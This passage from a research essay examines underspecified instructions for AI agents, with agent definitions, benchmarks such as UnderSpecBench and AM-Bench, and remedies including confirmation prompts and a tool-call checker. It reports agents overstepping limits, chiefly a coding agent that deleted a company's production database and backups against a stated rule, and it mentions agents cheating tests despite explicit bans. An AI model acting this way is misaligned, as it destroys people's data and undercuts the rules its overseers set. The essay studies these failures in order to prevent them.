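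Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework accounts for constraints, which Chan et al.'s four characteristics do not. They treat "achieve X without letting Y happen" as a more complex goal than X alone. A system that can free up space on a server without deleting any record the company must keep is more capable than one that can only free up space, and it rates higher on goal complexity. They also connect goal complexity to oversight. When an agent has a simple goal, such as summarising a document, someone can check its output against the instruction, but this gets harder as the goal involves more trade-offs and longer plans.

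### Two halves in the 2025 index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which succeeded the first index in February 2026, drew on both frameworks. It included 30 of 95 candidates. Each of the 30 had to meet all four agency criteria (autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality), whereas the first index had accepted some combination of criteria. Each also had to meet criteria for real-world impact and for practicality, such as being available to the public.

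Underspecification now falls mainly under two of these criteria, goal complexity and generality. For goal complexity, an agent must be able to pursue a high-level objective such as "make money". In practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. For generality, it must handle "under-specified instructions" and adapt to new tasks, but Staufer and colleagues describe no practical test for this. A smaller part of underspecification falls under environmental interaction, which in practice requires that an agent can choose its own tools.

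This split could be an improvement if "under-specified instructions" means incomplete ones, because the index then separates an agent that finds its own method from one that handles an unclear request. The phrase could equally mean instructions that leave the method open, in which case the two criteria overlap. Three tool calls is also a low threshold, which an agent could meet by searching for a flight, opening a page and filling in a form.

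The September 2026 survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) makes almost no use of the idea. It groups ways of evaluating agents under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (consistency over time). The word "underspecified" appears only where the survey reproduces Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of goal complexity. It does quote an Anthropic definition close to the original idea, in which language models direct their own processes, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks".

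| Work | Where the idea appears | What it has become |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2023 | One of four characteristics | Ability to reach a given goal without a concrete specification of how |
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Part of a one-sentence definition | Behaviour that nobody specified in advance |
| *Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024 | One of four axes | How far the system's behaviour is specified |
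| Casper and colleagues, 2025 | One of four properties for inclusion | Ability to reach a given goal without a precise specification of how |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | Autonomy, goal complexity and generality | Acting without step-by-step guidance; interpreting unclear objectives |
| Staufer and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly goal complexity and generality | Doing high-level tasks without step-by-step instructions; handling "under-specified instructions" |
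| Lassiter and Bent, 2026 | No heading of its own | A phrase in a borrowed scale |

### What a separate dimension would show

The autonomy ratings in the 2025 index show how underspecification can be left out. They are based on the user's role, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. Thirteen of the 30 systems are platforms for automating business tasks. On many of them, an employee lays out the triggers, actions and safeguards on a visual canvas, and the finished agent then runs automatically, for example when a new email arrives. Staufer and colleagues rate agents built with one such product, HubSpot's Breeze, at L5 once they run automatically, and Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent, at L4 to L5.

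These ratings correctly show that nobody has to step in while either agent works. But someone may have planned many of the business agent's steps in advance, while the browser agent has to work out its own steps on websites that its user may never have seen. If the browser agent does something strange, the user has no predefined plan to check it against. Rating underspecification would distinguish the two agents, as long as the rating also accounted for the choices the business agent makes within each step.

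Chan and colleagues had similarly used the lack of low-level instructions, along with their focus on systems that act in open-ended settings over long periods, to distinguish their subject from earlier research on automated decision-making. A program that refuses benefit claims by a fixed rule can do great harm with no human involved, but a critic can at least read the rule. Calling both this program and an agent that devises its own procedure "autonomous" makes it easy to forget that they need different kinds of scrutiny.

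Treating underspecification as a separate dimension wouldn't settle which methods an agent may use. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, whether the instruction carries implicit limits, and when the agent should report back or ask for consent. For Kolt, a legal scholar, this is partly a question of authority. An agent might be able to find fifty ways to make the money but have permission to use only five. Underspecification concerns the agent's ability to find these methods, so a user couldn't infer from a high score whether the agent will use only the permitted ones.

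### Measuring it

Chan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers develop quantitative and qualitative metrics for agency, partly to study when agency causes or accompanies harm. They cited work measuring long-term planning and goal-directedness, but none measuring underspecification. The later frameworks don't fill this gap. The first index compares systems with ChatGPT-4o, and the second sets minimum requirements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave consistent measurement to future work, though they suggest starting points, such as judging a goal's complexity by the length of the plan it needs.

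Several of the measures Lassiter and Bent collected are similar to underspecification but don't measure it. Goal completion rate is the share of tasks an agent finishes, but by itself it doesn't show how much help the agent had. Plan adherence compares an agent's actions with a reference plan, step by step, so an agent that finds a better route scores lower. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would have counted as a mistake if the plan had come from a human expert. A scale for "volition" runs from systems that depend fully on their prompts to ones that sustain their own direction. This is more similar to underspecification, but systems score higher for starting things by themselves, whereas underspecification concerns a goal that somebody else provides.

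A more direct test would give a system the same tasks twice, once with a full procedure and once with only the goal. Suppose one agent completes 90 per cent of the tasks with the procedure and 81 per cent without it, while another falls from 90 to 18. The first rates much higher on underspecification for those tasks, even though the two are equally good at following instructions. Both versions would need the same context and constraints, or the test would partly measure how the agents handle incomplete instructions. The test also wouldn't work for a system that knows more than whoever writes the procedure, as AlphaGo probably would.

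Such a test would also help separate two possible sources of harm that a single autonomy score can't distinguish. If researchers varied how much of the procedure they supplied and, separately, whether a person had to approve each action, they could see how much harm comes from leaving the procedure open and how much from the lack of approval.

Chan and colleagues also suggested that it might be beneficial to use metrics to agree on a threshold of agency, and to forbid systems above it in certain consequential sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. The first index's ChatGPT-4o bar is a rough threshold of this kind, but it only determines what goes into a database. The exact definition of agency would matter a great deal for a legal threshold, which would need some way to combine the four characteristics, and Chan and colleagues don't weight them.

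The rule would also have to define underspecification as either an ability of the agent or a property of its instructions. If it's an ability, a hospital couldn't lower a capable agent's score by scripting its every step, so the rule might ban a safe use. If it depends on how fully someone has specified the agent's behaviour, the hospital could bring the same agent below the threshold by writing a detailed procedure, then bring it back above by deleting a few paragraphs.

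## What experiments with incomplete instructions show

Researchers have measured harm from incomplete instructions far more often than harm from leaving the choice of means to the agent. In ToolEmu, an early test from 2023, Ruan and colleagues studied the risks that arise when a harmless request leaves out details or constraints. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a language model imitated the agent's tools, so mistakes couldn't damage a real system. By 2026, researchers could also study real accidents.

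One of them happened that April to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. The agent resolved the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent never asked for confirmation and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The company later recovered the data.

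Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case of missing scope, because the instruction did not confine the agent to staging. But according to Chandler, the agent had also been told not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, so the deletion broke a stated rule. Nobody had told the agent how to deal with mismatched credentials, which is a question of means. Afterwards the agent wrote that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution, but a language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it.

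### Unclear targets

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, published in July 2026, to measure how often agents overstep in this kind of work. It covers 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the business of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical jobs are deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family has its basis in a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each one, Ji and colleagues wrote a complete instruction by hand and derived 31 variants from it by swapping phrases, which gives 2,208 prompts. The wording varies in three ways:

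- Intent has four levels, depending on how clearly the user states the action they want.
- The target also has four levels, from a unique name down to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. A mistake either stays on a contained system or spreads through a shared or production one.

The environment, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording. A script compares the system's state before and after each run. A run is a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing broader or more destructive than necessary. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, all with confirmation switched off.

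In runs where the agents acted, they overstepped 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time by acting on a wrong object, going further than necessary, or both. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the share of all runs was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent because agents often stopped without acting. The two measures can rank agents quite differently. DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 83 per cent of runs and overstepped in a larger share of all runs than any other combination of model and harness, but its rate among runs with an action was one of the lowest.

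Safe success fell most when the instruction left the target unclear. Among runs in which the agent acted, it dropped from 67.9 per cent when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6 per cent when the reference was vaguest. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents could often work out the intent if they knew which object the user meant.

The 8.6 per cent is weaker evidence of poor ability than it seems, because Ji and colleagues graded agents against a target that the instruction didn't identify. If "the old one" could mean any of five branches, an agent that picks one at random is right 20 per cent of the time, however capable it is. It is more informative that agents still acted in 59.5 per cent of the runs with the vaguest targets.

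Higher stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 per cent when it would spread. A careful employee might guess which scratch file to delete but would check first with a production database. These agents didn't make that distinction, at least not in response to a change of wording.

Agents overreached most on systems that many services share. On seven of the benchmark's nine types of system, they exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs. The rate was 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, though Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate. They attribute the difference to the structure of the task. Deleting a build file affects only that file, but silencing an alert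 or changing a quota may require editing settings that also govern other things.

### Missing goals and missing limits

Ji and colleagues mostly varied how clearly the user identified the action and its object. In AM-Bench, from October 2026, Huang and colleagues also removed the rules. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio, reporting on access logs and setting directory permissions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all.

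The experiments measured completion (whether the agent did the work) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the constraints in the complete instructions), and success required both.

| Instruction | Completion, % | Compliance, % | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
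| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Without a goal, most agents left the work unfinished but broke no rules. Some of these failures were good behaviour, since an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted got no reply and was scored as incomplete. Unclear context mainly made agents search more. With ambiguous context, they used about 181,000 tokens (chunks of text a model reads or writes) per run, compared with 107,000 for the complete version.

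Missing constraints had the opposite effect from missing goals. Agents finished the work about as often as with complete instructions, but every run that finished had broken a rule. Completion rates alone would therefore have made the omission look harmless. This condition is the most relevant to the argument about open means, which assumes that some effective plans break unstated limits.

But the zero is due in large part to how Huang and colleagues wrote the tasks. In one of them, an agent has to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version without constraints drops the prohibition and the warning, and also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful before finishing.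 An agent that opens the packet is following a suggestion in the request, and a new human assistant might easily have done the same. The guidelines for writing the variants allow such suggestions in other tasks too.

The missing-constraint result shows that agents readily use whatever tools a request seems to offer, and that their success at the task doesn't reveal this. It doesn't show that agents ignore limits any sensible person would infer. In the ambiguous version of the meeting task, the request still rules out clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of submitting the work. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in just under half of runs.

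### Why agents rarely ask about limits

Agents asked the user for information or permission in 31.8 per cent of AM-Bench runs with the goal missing, but in only 4.9 per cent of those with the constraints missing. When an agent receives an input file and no goal, the omission is obvious. In one such run, an agent working on directory permissions inspected the policy and then asked which configuration the user wanted. An instruction with a missing constraint looks complete and doesn't prompt a question, because the agent has been told what to produce and has the tools to produce it.

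Agents in UnderSpecBench showed a similar pattern, asking more as the target became less clear but hardly more as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent a question somebody can answer, such as which of these four branches to delete. A large blast radius signals danger but doesn't identify a missing fact. Very vague intent also left agents with little to ask about. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs in which it asked a question rose to 63.1 per cent at the third of the four intent levels, then fell to 49.6 per cent at the vaguest.

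An agent could ask whether there is anything it mustn't touch, as human contractors do on a first visit. But if it asked before every task, users would soon answer without thinking, and someone who forgot a constraint when writing the request may well forget it again when asked.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task. With the goal missing, success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. With the constraints missing, it rose from zero to only 3.2 per cent. The arithmetic is simple: agents asked in 4.9 per cent of runs, and the matching complete runs succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time, so

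0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032.

Even this is generous, because it assumes the user supplies everything missing, and it doesn't count any rule the agent broke before asking. Agents almost never asked about constraints, although answers would have helped quite often when they did.

### From incomplete instructions to open means

Two of the three models in UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and stronger models might guess less. AM-Bench gives some reason to doubt this, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the two lowest averages across the incomplete versions. Outside benchmarks, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had interpreted routine instructions as granting more permission than they did.

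A more serious limitation is that neither benchmark varies underspecification in Chan et al.'s sense. The experimenters changed what the agent knew about the result, the object, the context or the limits. They didn't compare an agent given a full procedure with one given only the goal. The missing-constraint condition in AM-Bench comes closest, because the goal stays the same while more ways of reaching it appear to be open, but the experimenters still removed a limit rather than a method.

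Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, varied how fully the instructions specified the method. They gave 11 models 169 tasks in Android apps, each with two sets of instructions. The concise set stated the goal and any necessary constraints, while the detailed set spelled out one working route step by step. The researchers measured whether agents finished and how often they strayed or looped, but not whether they did any harm. Taking a different valid route didn't count as straying. Even so, 51 per cent of the successful runs, across both sets of instructions, included a wrong turn or a loop. These lapses weren't necessarily harmful, since a wrong turn may just mean opening the wrong menu and going back.

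*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) did measure unsafe behaviour. It tested agents with "skills", files of guidance that an agent retrieves for a type of task. Removing the procedures from these files reduced unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. Agents whose files had procedures but no descriptions behaved unsafely more often than agents whose files had descriptions but no procedures, by 6.1 to 18.8 percentage points. The requests were harmful, so a procedure helped the agent do something it shouldn't have done. The result fits the case of the novice who lacks a method for doing damage, but gives little evidence about harmless requests that leave the means open.

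No published experiment seems to vary only the amount of procedural detail in instructions for harmless tasks and count the resulting harm. Conventions in benchmark design may partly explain this. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises authors to state the end result and let the agent work out the rest, and criticises step-by-step instructions as too prescriptive. That is sensible for measuring ability, but if every task leaves the means open, there are no tasks with specified steps for comparison.

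### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for stating limits in the instructions. Agents complied in 98.7 per cent of AM-Bench runs with complete instructions. In the AM-Bench example, however, the warnings appeared in the tool descriptions as well as in the request, so it isn't clear which led the agents to comply. Huang and colleagues recommend that users with little time state the constraints first, then the result they want, then the context. Ji and colleagues add that users should name the exact object. Neither group tested its advice on real users.

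Obeying was also easy in the AM-Bench example, because the agent didn't need the forbidden files to finish. In Vaid's experiments, where agents could pass the tests only by cheating, an explicit ban often failed. The PocketOS agent also had a rule, and broke it when deleting something looked like a way past an obstacle. A written limit is probably least reliable when following it would keep the agent from its goal.

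Agents seem to ask more questions when their harness has a built-in way to ask the user. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in its maker's own harness, Codex, but in 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. AM-Bench also found large differences between harnesses. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses.

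More questions did not come with less overstepping, though. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.6 per cent of all runs in Codex and 32.2 per cent in OpenCode, and its safe success rate was 15.5 per cent in Codex and 25.3 per cent in OpenCode. The harnesses differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking. Still, the results suggest that an agent can ask more often without asking in the cases where it would otherwise do harm.

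Agents can also look up what they don't know. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents complete requests but hid safety facts from the tools' replies, such as the limit on a payment the agent was about to make. Each task had one version where the action was allowed and one where it wasn't, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. When the researchers added an audit tool that returned the hidden facts on request, all ten models took unsafe actions less often. Some agents still didn't use the tool, or got the facts and acted wrongly anyway. An organisation could put its standing rules in such a tool, which would help with constraints that the user forgets to mention.

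Requiring confirmation for irreversible actions would have given someone at PocketOS a chance to stop the deletion. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a human in the loop for shared systems and allowing full autonomy where a mistake can affect only one object. They also suggest that the operating system block or hold certain commands, such as recursive deletes, regardless of why the agent issues them. They didn't test either measure. Limiting confirmation to a few dangerous actions should at least make users less likely to approve everything out of habit.

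An automatic check could reduce the number of actions that reach a human. She and her colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which examines each tool call before it runs and looks for support in the user's request, the tool documentation and what has happened so far. It checks in turn whether the tool fits the task, whether the details of the call have a source, and whether the agent has settled on one reading of an unclear request. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and the agent proposes to send him money, the call fails the first check.

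She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a language model to judge each action, using 11 underlying models. On records of agents doing something the user hadn't intended, ProvenanceGuard cut the error rate from 44.3 to 2.1 per cent on one benchmark and from 32.4 to 18.7 per cent on another. It also interrupted 13.0 per cent of successful tasks, compared with 31.2 per cent for the language model alone.

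This approach suits unstated constraints because it can exclude an action that the request gives no reason for, even if no rule forbids it. For example, nothing in a routine staging task supports deleting a production database. The approach would be less useful for the AM-Bench meeting task, where the request seems to support opening the forbidden packet. When the means are left open, it may also exclude good but unusual solutions that have little support in the request.

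The remaining option is to train agents to judge for themselves. Ji and colleagues propose rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it isn't, because rewarding only completion favours agents that guess. They haven't tested this. OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also calls for judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. AM-Bench's missing-constraint tasks would be a poor test of such training, since good judgement doesn't help much when the request suggests the forbidden step. A fairer test would remove both the rule and the suggestion but leave a clue, such as a folder named "payroll – private", that would let a careful person work out the rule.
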